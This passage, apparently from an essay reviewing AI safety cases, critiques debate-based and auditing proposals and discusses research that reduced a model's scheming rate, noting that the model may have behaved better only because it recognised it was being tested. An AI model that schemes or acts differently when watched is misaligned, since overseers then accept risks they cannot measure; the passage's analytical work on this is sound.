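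The complaint about finished models only partly applies to the debate sketch, because its central evidence is a theory of how training shapes the agent, and it calls for training and checking to continue while the agent is in use. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to monitor AI systems after release and withdraw approval if the safety case no longer holds. But neither paper shows how a company would manage hazards from the first design decision until it retires the model.

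Even with better discipline, developers would still lack the missing measurements. Feakins and colleagues illustrate how a developer might handle remaining risk with research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might then record the last 1% as a risk it accepts. But Højmark and colleagues, who work at the same two organisations, report from earlier research that training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. If the model behaved better only because it recognised a test, the developer would have accepted a 1% risk without knowing the actual risk.
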